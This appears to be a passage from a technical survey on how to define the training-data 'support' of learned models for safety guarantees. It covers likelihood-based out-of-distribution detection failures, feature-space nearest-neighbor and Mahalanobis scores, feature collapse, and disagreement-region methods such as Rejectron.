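A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. House numbers had the higher average log density, even though the model was not trained on any. The difference corresponds to a density about 10^994 times that of a test photograph. Any density threshold low enough to include most of the test photographs would also have included the house numbers.

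Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five separately trained flows did not help. A flow trained on house numbers did assign lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers, so the effect was not symmetric. Images of a single uniform color received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to the spread of the pixel values. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the photographs, nearer the peak. Reducing an image's contrast moved it further inward and raised its likelihood.

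In the Gaussian case, this effect grows strongly with dimension. Suppose the genuine inputs have standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the foreign inputs have 0.9, and both are scored with the exact density of the genuine inputs. In one dimension, a foreign input has a higher density than a genuine one in 53% of pairs. In 1,000 dimensions, this rises to 99.95%, because the log density is on average 405 nats below the peak for foreign inputs and 500 for genuine ones.

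### Rival explanations

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failures to image complexity, because simple images get high likelihoods whatever data the model was trained on. They correct the score with an estimate of each image's complexity. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds the same strong effect of complexity in diffusion models. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* adds a mechanism for flows. They learn correlations between neighboring pixels, and images of house numbers share many of these correlations with photographs.

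Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error when a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigns high density to house numbers. They argue that the true distribution of those photographs would never produce a house number, so its density there should be zero. Their example shows that an error too small to notice in tests on real data can make a model rank foreign inputs above genuine ones. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million items, and a model moves 1% of the probability onto 10,000 foreign items. Each foreign item is now slightly more probable than each genuine one. The model still produces a genuine item 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on genuine data falls only from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 foreign items, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking, and the log-likelihood falls by only 0.0001.

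They also trained a model directly to assign low density to foreign images, and it still fitted the genuine images well. Evidently, the genuine data alone do not determine how foreign images rank by density.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can assign high density to images that it never generates. Its three-dimensional example mixes a pancake-shaped Gaussian, representing the genuine data, with a needle-shaped one. Suppose both have standard deviation 1 along their long directions and 0.0001 across them, and only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. The density at the needle's center is still ten times that at the pancake's center, because the needle is thin in one more direction and so has 10,000 times less volume.

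The effect grows with the difference in dimension. If a 10-dimensional and a 20-dimensional surface have unit size and equal probability, adding noise of standard deviation 0.01 makes the density about 10^16 times higher on the 10-dimensional surface. If image data lie on several surfaces of different dimensions, as Brown and colleagues propose, a density threshold will favor the surfaces with the fewest dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues therefore add a second threshold, on the local intrinsic dimension that the model implies around each image, and accept an image only if both its density and this dimension are high. Their results matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same models.

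These accounts are partly compatible, since complexity predicts which foreign images will score high and low intrinsic dimension explains why the model rarely generates them. The main dispute is whether a perfect density model would fix the problem. It would not in the Gaussian example, but in that example the genuine and foreign inputs have overlapping support. Zhang and colleagues think that photographs and house numbers do not overlap, but concede that nobody can test this. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the supports overlap.

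Work in 2026 has made the dependence on entropy more precise. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an earlier identity for the gap in average log-likelihood between genuine data P and foreign data Q under a model P_θ:

gap = KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a model fits a distribution and is zero for a perfect fit. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the model fits P perfectly, KL(Q‖P_θ) is about 10 nats, and the foreign data have about 105 nats less entropy. The gap is therefore about −95 nats, so the foreign data have a higher average log-likelihood under the model.

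Kim and Yoon then added Gaussian noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. When the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, the flow ranked nearly every genuine image above nearly every noisy house number. Their full method uses the features of a separate pretrained network to compare each image with the training images, and adds more noise the less similar they are. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. The information about what the image showed therefore came from the feature comparison, and the density measured how much noise had been added.

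The failures are much rarer in data with fewer coordinates. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random genuine input above a random anomaly. The flow had the best average, 0.86, and did worse than chance on only one dataset. The one-class support vector machine averaged 0.66. Plain likelihood also beat the typicality test. When they reduced images from 1,024 independent components to 30, the score for telling CIFAR-100 photographs from house numbers rose from 0.08 to 0.35, which is still worse than chance.

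For the taxiing aircraft, this favors a density over two numbers, its position and heading, rather than over the camera image. But the system has to estimate them from the image, and an unfamiliar image can produce ordinary values. An average score of 0.86 also means that about one pair in seven is in the wrong order, which is far too many for a safety proof.

Researchers still use densities but increasingly combine them with other measurements. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a shift from using the input's likelihood toward testing a generative model's internal representation. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) still includes likelihood and typicality among its benchmarks for brain recordings, along with a method that estimates how common the values of several model statistics are on genuine data.

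### The same data in other coordinates

Density fails the requirement of independence from encoding, and Le Lan and Dinh show how badly. Their objection applies even with a perfect density, any number of dimensions and no foreign dataset. If an invertible change of coordinates turns x into z, then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det(∂z/∂x)|.

A standard Gaussian variable x has a density p(x) that is about 3,000 times lower at x = 4 than at x = 0. Suppose we change the coordinate to u = Φ(x), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The derivative of Φ is p, so the density of u is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The same two inputs are now u = 0.99997 and u = 0.5, and their densities are equal.

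Level sets no longer separate common inputs from rare ones, because the density of u is constant. In the old coordinate, the smallest region with 95% of the probability is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. In the new one, every region with 95% of the probability has total length 0.95, so all of them are equally small. One of these regions leaves out u from 0.475 to 0.525, and so rejects the inputs with x between −0.06 and 0.06, which have the highest density in the old coordinate. The typical set also fails to separate inputs, because the log density of u is always 0 and so is its entropy, which makes every input exactly typical.

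The same construction works in many dimensions for any distribution whose density is positive throughout a convex region. It replaces the first coordinate with its cumulative probability, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, and so on, which spreads the data evenly over a cube. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to give each input x a new density of exactly s(x), for almost any chosen positive function s, by replacing the last coordinate with the integral of p/s along it. Someone can therefore make a particular set of ordinary inputs look anomalous by choosing an s that is small there, without changing the fitted density model.

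Requiring the data to have a standard distribution in the new coordinates does not help. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a change of coordinates that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of two chosen inputs. They spread the data evenly, rotate a small disc so that the two points trade places, and then undo the spreading. A network that encodes its inputs as a perfect Gaussian can therefore put a rare kind of input near the center or far from it.

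Zhang and colleagues answer that a point outside the support stays outside under any such change. That is correct, but it applies only to the support as probabilists define it, which is usually the whole space.

### Choosing what to compare the density with

A stronger reply is that some coordinates are better than others. An engineer measures speed in meters per second and has no reason to replace it with its cumulative probability. Changing to feet per second divides every density by the same number, so the ranking of speeds by density stays the same.

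But a physical quantity can often be described in several natural coordinates. Suppose a car's training data are spread evenly over speeds v from 1 to 30 meters per second, and we want a density level set that contains 90% of them. In terms of v, all speeds have equal density, so the level set is not unique. In terms of v², which is proportional to kinetic energy and to braking distance at constant deceleration, the density is 30 times higher at the lowest speed than at the highest, and the level set leaves out speeds above 27.1 m/s. In terms of 1/v, the time taken to cover a meter, it leaves out speeds below 3.9 m/s. All three coordinates are legitimate, so whether the guarantee covers fast driving depends on which one is chosen.

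Pixels are an even less natural choice. Manufacturers tune cameras for particular tasks, and software then adjusts and shrinks the images, so a density over pixels partly reflects decisions made without safety in mind.

The choice becomes explicit if we compare p with a second distribution q, called the background or reference, and define the region by

p(x)/q(x) ≥ λ.

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio and the region stay the same. An ordinary level set is the special case in which q is uniform in the chosen coordinates, so using one assumes that unusual inputs are equally likely in equal volumes of that space. For images, this means expecting unusual inputs to look like random static, because nearly all of pixel space is static.

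With a background distribution q, the region has a clear justification, because among all tests that wrongly reject the same share of genuine inputs, the ratio test catches the most inputs drawn from q. But someone has to specify in advance how unfamiliar inputs will be distributed. Zhang and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, because every test based on a single number computed from the input does no better than guessing against some alternative distribution. If the camera fails in a way that q makes improbable, the resulting images can have a high ratio and fall inside the region.

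Coverage avoids this problem because a region that holds 95% of the training distribution in one coordinate system holds 95% in all of them. Conformal methods can set the region's threshold on held-out data even when the density estimate is poor. A threshold alone does not keep a moving system inside the region, but Lyapunov density models try to do this by accounting for the system's dynamics.

The uniform error bound has no such support, because neither p nor q refers to the function being learned. Zeni and colleagues found that density tracked the average error of their atomic models, but an input in a high-density region need not be close to a training example. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a typical new input is about 40 away from the nearest of a million training points, which is farther than its distance from the empty center. Guth and colleagues estimate that there are about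 10^5,180 natural images at the resolution they studied, so nearly every image in the region where data are "common" is absent from every model's training set.

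## The feature-space neighborhood view: support as closeness to known examples

The neighborhood view counts an input as inside the training support only if it is close to some training example. This definition excludes inputs that can have a high density but don't resemble any training example. It requires a way to measure closeness, and pixel distance is a poor measure because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values but not what it shows. Supporters therefore usually compare the features that a trained network computes, hoping that distance between features tracks difference in meaning.

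### Balls around the training points

In 1980 Luc Devroye and Gary Wise proposed a simple estimate of an unknown distribution's support. It places a ball of radius r around each of the n training points and takes their union:

Ŝ = B(x₁, r) ∪ B(x₂, r) ∪ … ∪ B(xₙ, r).

A new input belongs to this region exactly when its nearest training point is at most r away. Unlike the convex hull, the region can have holes and separate pieces. It also has some thickness everywhere, which a surface does not.

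A small radius leaves gaps between the balls, and a large one takes in places where no data occur. Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2023), in *On standardness*, review the usual condition for choosing r. It requires that, for some δ > 0, every small ball centered on a point of the support has a probability of at least δ times its volume. A support with a sharp spike violates the condition, because samples hardly ever land near the tip. When it holds, r should be larger than

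[2 ln n / (n δ ω_d)]^(1/d),

where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.

For 10,000 points spread uniformly over a unit square, δ is 1/4, because only a quarter of a small ball at a corner lies within the square. The formula gives a radius of about 0.05. For the same number of points in a 128-dimensional unit cube, δ is 2^(−128) and the radius is about 5.3. Two random points in that cube are typically 4.6 apart, so a single ball would contain nearly the whole cube.

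The union of balls approaches the true support slowly as data are added. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) cites a result that the Hausdorff distance between the two shrinks like (ln n / n)^(1/d), so halving the distance takes at least 2^d times as much data. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension, a version of the condition uses that dimension instead of d, as does the covering count in the manifold view.

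The radius also depends on δ, which nobody knows for real data. Cholaquidis and colleagues found that the standard estimate of δ performs poorly even with large samples, and they proposed a correction. They also proved that no finite sample can show whether the condition holds.

### What closeness buys

Being near a training point limits the error if the error cannot change too quickly. Suppose the difference f̂ − f between the learned and the true function has Lipschitz constant L. By the triangle inequality, for any training point xᵢ,

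‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f̂(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)‖ + L‖x − xᵢ‖.

The error at x is at most the error at the nearest training point plus L times the distance to it. If no training error exceeds e₀ and the largest tolerable error is ε, every input within

r = (ε − e₀)/L

of a training point meets the tolerance. The union of balls with this radius therefore has the uniform error bound that a support-restricted guarantee needs. Knuth and colleagues rely on an inequality of this kind for their trusted domain in robot planning.

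The constant L is at most L̂ + L_f, the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the true function. Engineers can compute an upper bound on L̂ from the network's weights, but they can't compute one on L_f from the training data, because the steepest slope between two training examples gives only a lower bound.

To see why, take any input x whose nearest training point is at distance ρ. Add a cone-shaped spike to the true function, with height h at x and falling to zero at distance ρ. Every training output stays the same, but the correct output at x changes by h. Both functions fit the training data equally well, so only outside knowledge, such as the physics of the system, can rule out the spike by limiting how steep the true function may be.

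The problem is worse in classification, because the correct output jumps between classes. Suppose the output for "cat" should be 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and a cat and a dog in the training set are Δ apart. If the network fits both examples, L̂ and L_f are each at least 1/Δ. Their sum is at least 2/Δ, so the bound on the error reaches 1/2 at a distance of Δ/4 or less. If the same L applies everywhere, one close pair with different labels shrinks every ball in the region.

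Closeness to known examples can still predict accuracy even where it does not guarantee it. Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments found this link, and it was stronger in the more accurate networks.

### Which features to measure

The same inequality works with distances between features. If φ is the feature map, replace ‖x − xᵢ‖ with ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖. The network's side of the bound becomes easier to calculate, because its output is usually a simple function of its last layer of features. But the true function must now satisfy

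‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_f ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

for every pair of inputs. In words, inputs with nearly the same features must have nearly the same right answers. That is an assumption about both the world and the feature map.

Most researchers use the last layer before the output, largely because it works. A theorem that Pedro Domingos proved in 2020 suggests a less arbitrary choice. For a model trained by gradient descent in very small steps, with N training examples,

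f̂(x) = f̂₀(x) − (1/N) Σ ∫ K_t(x, xₙ) ℓ′ₙ(t) dt.

Here f̂₀ is the model before training, and ℓ′ₙ(t) measures how strongly example n still pulls on the output at time t. K_t(x, xₙ) is the inner product of the tangent features of x and xₙ, which are gradients of the model's output with respect to its weights. A training example affects the prediction at x only to the extent that these gradients align. If K_t were zero for every example throughout training, the prediction at x would stay at its random starting value.

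*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends the formula to common training methods, which use random batches of examples and finite step sizes. The extension describes the model's average output, with an error proportional to the step size, and its assumptions exclude ReLU networks. Gradient similarity is therefore a principled measure of which examples a prediction draws on. However, it takes a lot of computation because it requires gradients from the whole course of training, and it does not show whether the true function varies slowly in the same space.

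### Scoring by nearest neighbors

In practice, researchers calculate a single score for each input and accept the input if the score passes a threshold. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the kth nearest training example:

1. Run every training image through the network and store the features from the layer before the output.
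2. Divide each feature vector by its length, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1.
3. Do the same for the new image, and find its distance to the kth nearest stored vector.
4. Accept the image if that distance is below a threshold, usually the one that accepts 95% of genuine images.

With k = 1, the accepted region is Devroye and Wise's union of balls around the stored feature vectors. With a larger k, an image has to lie in at least k of the balls, so being close to one odd training example is not enough. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

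On ImageNet, the second step, dividing each feature vector by its length, cut the share of foreign images accepted by 61 percentage points. Genuine images tend to produce longer feature vectors than foreign ones, and long vectors are far apart even when their directions are similar.

Computing the score is fast enough for many control systems. It took about 10 milliseconds per ImageNet image, including the time to run the network, and the braking controller allows 50 milliseconds. Keeping only 1% of the training images made it faster and hardly changed the score's accuracy.

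The nearest-neighbor score is also a density estimate. If k of n training points lie within distance r of an input, the density there is roughly k/n divided by the volume of a ball of radius r. Sun and colleagues prove that their rule matches the best possible decision based on this estimate if foreign inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense regions. The density view assumes the same uniform background, but in pixel space instead of feature space.

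### Scoring by distance to class averages

Kimin Lee and colleagues had proposed a different score in 2018. It summarizes each class by the average μ_c of its feature vectors, and the spread around those averages by one covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share. An input's distance from class c is

(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and its score is the smallest such distance over all classes. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step for more in directions where the training features vary little. The accepted region is a union of ellipsoids, one for each class.

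The Mahalanobis score has one advantage over nearest neighbors. Like halfspace depth, it does not change under invertible affine transformations of the features, such as stretching, rotating or shifting them. It therefore partly meets the requirement of independence from encoding, but it still depends on the features the network learned.

In the 2022 comparison, the nearest-neighbor score did better than the Mahalanobis score. On ImageNet, with a standard ResNet-50 network, it accepted 55% of foreign images on average, while the Mahalanobis score accepted 87%. The rates varied widely with the type of image. The nearest-neighbor score accepted 11% of texture images but 78% of pictures from a collection of places.

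*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced much of the weakness to the lengths of the feature vectors. If each class followed a Gaussian distribution with the shared covariance, the lengths within a class would hardly vary, but in many networks they vary widely, both within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors then get small distances whether they are genuine or not. Black or single-color images often produce short vectors, so they passed as genuine when they should have been easy to reject.

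They correct this by dividing each feature vector by its length before calculating the averages and the covariance. They tested the correction on 44 ImageNet models and five collections of foreign images. The figures below are the percentages of foreign images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of genuine ones.

| Score | Average of 44 models | Best model (a large EVA-02) |
| --- | --- | --- |
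| Probability of the network's top class | 52.7% | 27.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 48.9% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 19.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 17.7% |

Mahalanobis++ beat the nearest-neighbor score on all 44 models, and on 30 of them it was the best method tested. With a ResNet-50 trained to group images of the same class together, the correction alone reduced the share of foreign images accepted from 95.5% to 44.5%. The correction did not help three models, two of which already had feature vectors of fairly even length. It also makes the score somewhat dependent on how the features are encoded, because stretching them changes which vectors are long.

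Most of the foreign collections contain some objects from ImageNet classes, so a few of the apparent mistakes are correct. On a collection whose makers had removed such images, the lowest share was 18.4%.

Those results are useful for a warning light but far too weak for a safety proof. Even with the best model, the test accepts more than one in six foreign images. It also rejects one in twenty genuine images, which would mean about 12 false alarms in the 238 steps of the braking benchmark. Loosening the threshold to reduce false alarms would let in more foreign images.

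### Balls that fill the middle

High dimensions cause another problem for any region made of balls. Researchers often use such regions to evaluate image generators. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside balls around real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls around generated ones. Each ball's radius is the distance from its center to its kth nearest neighbor in the same set.

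*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) considers real data spread over a sphere of radius 1. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so two random points on the sphere are about √2 apart. Unless the sample grows exponentially with the dimension, a point's nearest neighbor is not much closer than that, so a ball around the point that reaches this neighbor has a radius of nearly √2.

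A new point at distance s from the center of the sphere is, by Pythagoras, about √(1 + s²) from a typical training point. If s is well below 1, this distance is less than √2 and the point falls inside the balls, but if s is well above 1, it falls outside them. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove that, as the dimension grows, the balls cover almost everything inside the sphere and almost nothing outside it.

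A generator whose images lie far inside the sphere therefore gets nearly perfect precision, while one whose images lie slightly outside gets almost zero. Recall has the opposite bias. A fixed radius would not solve the problem, because the balls must be about as wide as the typical nearest-neighbor distance to contain new genuine inputs.

The proof covers only spheres, but Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed saw the same pattern in a network's features for photographs of faces and for CIFAR-10. Images with contrast reduced to 40% had higher precision than images at normal or increased contrast. Fog or a dirty lens can reduce contrast in a similar way, so a monitor of this kind, like one based on likelihood, might accept the images it should flag.

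Dividing features by their length removes differences in distance from the origin, which may be partly why it helps. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed propose another repair. They also draw balls around the generated images, check whether each ball contains a real image, and use the lower of the two resulting shares. This works for evaluating a generator, which can produce thousands of images, but a monitor that judges one camera image at a time has no such sample.

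### Different inputs with the same features

A network learns features that help with its task and can discard everything else. Two very different inputs get the same features if they differ only in what the network discards. This is called feature collapse, and it happened to the center of the ring when the feature map kept only the horizontal coordinate.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because training had never required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from the three training classes in only 53.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

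Feature collapse invalidates the error inequality. If a cat and a dog have the same features but different right answers, no finite L_f satisfies the condition on the true function. The dog can then be at distance zero from a training example while the network's answer is wrong.

Some different inputs will inevitably have the same features. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from a sphere to a space with fewer dimensions than the one containing the sphere sends at least one pair of opposite points to the same place. ResNet-50 turns the 150,528 pixel values of an ImageNet picture into 2,048 features, so every sphere in pixel space has a pair of opposite points with identical features. Much of this overlap is harmless, since a classifier should ignore small changes in lighting or noise. It is dangerous when the two inputs have different correct labels, and the training set need not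 contain any examples of such pairs. Inputs can also be designed to mislead scores based on feature distance.

### Keeping different inputs apart

Two methods from 2020 were designed to prevent collapse, in which the network maps different inputs to the same features, during training. One of them, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), by Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives each class a center in feature space and scores an input by its closeness to the nearest center. Training adds a penalty when the output changes too little or too much in response to small changes in the input. The penalty for changing too little discourages collapse.

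The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), by Jeremiah Liu and colleagues, works on residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. It rescales the weights to keep the Lipschitz constant of g below some α < 1. For a layer h(x) = x + g(x), the triangle inequality then gives

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

Two different inputs to such a layer can't produce the same output. The last part of the network is an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training features.

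The limits weaken with each added layer. With α = 0.5 and ten layers, the distance between two inputs could shrink to a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold. The lower limit also fails at any layer that reduces the number of coordinates, and most image networks need at least one such layer.

Both methods require special training, and DUQ's penalty slows each training step because it requires second derivatives. Müller and Hein note that the best results often come from networks pretrained on large datasets, which most users cannot retrain. They add that a related approach, fitting several Gaussians to the features of a specially trained network, has worked on small datasets, but that attempts to add it to existing ImageNet networks have failed.

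Another problem is that these methods preserve distances between inputs, when the reason for using features was that those distances are a poor guide to meaning. A network that keeps every pixel difference leaves two pictures of the same cat far apart, but one that keeps only the differences that matter for its task may give dogs and cats nearly the same features.

### Unfamiliar, foreign or wrong

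Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to these scores can fix the underlying problem. The scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but detecting foreign inputs means estimating whether an input came from a different distribution. Training a network only to separate the training classes does not require it to learn the features needed for that estimate.

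Li and colleagues support the argument by measuring two sources of error. To measure how much information the features contain about foreign images, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both genuine and foreign images, which a real monitor could not do. Even this classifier made errors on difficult foreign images, and it fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect score with a very large network pretrained on internet images. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

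The other source of error is that most features are irrelevant to detecting any particular kind of foreign image. When Li and colleagues used the foreign images themselves to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of foreign images made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing which kind of foreign image to expect.

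Describing the genuine data more accurately does not reliably improve detection either. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class of ImageNet features, then worsened the fit by replacing the covariance with a cruder one. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. This seems to conflict with Mahalanobis++, where detection was better when the features were closer to Gaussian. The two experiments changed different things, and both used only certain foreign images, so neither shows that detection generally improves or worsens with the fit.

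One could instead train the network on examples of foreign images. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a network to be uncertain about a set of foreign images. This improved detection of most new kinds of object, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones.

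Feature scores may work better in practice than this argument suggests. Larger and more varied training generally improves them, as Li and colleagues accept, and the best model in the Mahalanobis++ tests rejected more than 80% of foreign images. These results support using feature scores in a system that only needs to catch most problems, but they are weaker evidence for a guarantee, because the share of foreign images a monitor catches depends on which ones the testers collected.

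A stronger reply is that a safety guarantee requires a limit on the model's error, not identification of the distribution an input came from. Closeness in feature space provides that limit whenever the true function varies slowly with the features. An X-ray from a new hospital comes from a different distribution, but the model's prediction may still be correct, and Li and colleagues themselves say that models should often handle such inputs instead of flagging them.

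That reply does not work for the classifier that had never seen a dog, because there the true function does not vary slowly with the features. A network trained to separate cats from dogs would have to place the same dog pictures far from the cats. Even if both networks were trained on identical cat images, the dogs would be inside the neighborhood of those images for the first network and outside it for the second.

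## The view that support depends on the functions being learned

The cats and dogs example suggests the more radical view that inputs alone can't determine where a model is right, because that depends on which functions remain possible after training.

The simplest case is a linear function of d coordinates, f(x) = a + b · x, observed without noise. It has d + 1 unknown coefficients, so d + 1 examples determine it everywhere if they are in general position (not all in one flat subspace of lower dimension). In 100 dimensions, 101 examples are enough, whereas it takes at least 7 × 10^22 Gaussian samples for their convex hull to have an even chance of containing a typical new point. If the function could be anything, even that many examples would determine its value only at the sampled points.

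### The disagreement region

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard vocabulary for this idea. The hypothesis class is the set of functions considered possible before training, and the version space is the subset that fits every training example. The disagreement region contains every input on which at least two functions in the version space give different answers, and the agreement region contains all other inputs.

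If the true function belongs to the hypothesis class, it also belongs to the version space, because it fits its own data. The answer that all functions in the version space share at an input in the agreement region must therefore be correct. At any input in the disagreement region, at least two functions fit all the data but give different answers, so nobody can guarantee either answer. The agreement region is therefore the largest region in which anyone can guarantee correct answers.

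Suppose the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 have label 0, and the inputs 5, 7 and 9 have label 1.

| Functions considered possible | Agreement region |
| --- | --- |
| Thresholds (0 below a cutoff, 1 above it) | Everything except the gap between 3 and 5 |
| Intervals (1 between two cutoffs, 0 elsewhere) | 3 and below, and from 5 to 9 |
| All functions | The six training inputs |

When the functions being learned are thresholds, the input 1,000 is inside the support even though it is far from every example, and 4 is outside even though there are examples on both sides of it.

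Some of the older definitions are special cases of this one. A linear classifier assigns label 1 to a halfspace and 0 to everything else. If all the training examples have label 0, a new input could have label 1 exactly when some halfspace contains it but none of the training inputs. Such a halfspace exists exactly when the new input is outside the convex hull of the training inputs, so the agreement region is the hull. For numerical outputs, we can require the remaining functions to differ by at most ε instead of agreeing exactly. If they all have Lipschitz constant at most L, they differ at x by at most 2L times the distance to the nearest training input, so the region contains a ball around each training input.

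To test a new input, we can add it to the training set with label 0 and look for a function that fits, then do the same with label 1. The input is in the disagreement region if both searches succeed. For linear classifiers, each search is a linear program. Re-encoding the inputs does not change the result, as long as we also rewrite the functions in the new coordinates.

For a large neural network, both searches would nearly always succeed. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) note in *Exactness at Inference* that a network with more parameters than data has infinitely many weight settings that fit the training set exactly and disagree elsewhere. If the hypothesis class includes every function the network can represent, the agreement region shrinks almost to the training set.

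### How much of the input space is left

The argument for the agreement region doesn't depend on the input distribution, so it holds for test inputs from any source, including an attacker. A shift in the inputs changes only the coverage, which is the fraction of inputs the classifier answers. A classifier that must never be wrong can have coverage of at most 1 − P(disagreement region), a matching limit that *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) credits to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener (2010).

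That share can be zero. In the interval example, suppose that every training label is 0. A very short interval could still lie between any two training inputs, so every new input is in the disagreement region. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) cites a theorem of El-Yaniv and Wiener in which such a classifier selects no inputs. The paper's own method avoids this problem by learning where one reasonably accurate classifier makes mistakes, which increases coverage but gives up certainty.

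How often a never-wrong classifier must abstain depends on the star number of the class of functions being learned. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains one function and, for each input, another function that disagrees with the first on that input but on no other input in the set. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for linear classifiers in the plane, because a line can separate any one point in a ring from the others, however many points the ring has. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), a class with star number s requires at most about s log T abstentions on T inputs drawn from one distribution. For thresholds, that is about 28 abstentions in the first million inputs. If the star number is infinite, the worst-case number of abstentions grows in proportion to T.

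### Abstaining only where test inputs fall

Most of a disagreement region may never matter, because no test input lands there. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use this to get a guarantee for arbitrary test inputs. In their model, PQ learning, the learner receives n labeled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabeled inputs from a test distribution Q, which can be completely different. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

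1. Fit h to the training data.
2. Among the functions in the class that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which the two differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the inputs it accepts but h misclassifies make up at most a share ε of all the test inputs, because otherwise the true function would have qualified in step 2. The algorithm also never rejects a training input, which for a class of limited complexity implies it rejects few new inputs from P.

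The measure of complexity is the VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that a new input from Q is both accepted and misclassified is at most 2ε*, and the chance that the algorithm rejects a new input from P is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

The guarantee holds for every P and Q. No earlier guarantee of this kind existed, even for intervals on a line. A second version of the theorem covers an attacker who sees h before choosing the test inputs.

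The theorem needs a great many images to guarantee a low error rate. Linear classifiers on the 128-pixel runway images have v = 129. With a million labeled images, a million unlabeled ones and δ = 0.01, ε* is about 0.12, so the theorem allows errors on 24% of test inputs. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 10^11 images of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can improve on the √(v/n) rate, whereas without a shift in distribution the error falls like v/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

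The algorithm also needs the test inputs in advance. Otherwise an attacker could find one mistake and repeat it endlessly. A content filter that reviews a day's images at once can meet this requirement, but the braking controller can't, because it sees one image at a time and its own actions affect the next.

The theorem also sets no absolute limit on the share of test inputs the algorithm rejects. That share is at most the rejection rate on inputs from P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, and this distance is 1 if P and Q do not overlap. A system could therefore satisfy the theorem by rejecting every image from a new camera, and it would then need a backup that can run indefinitely.

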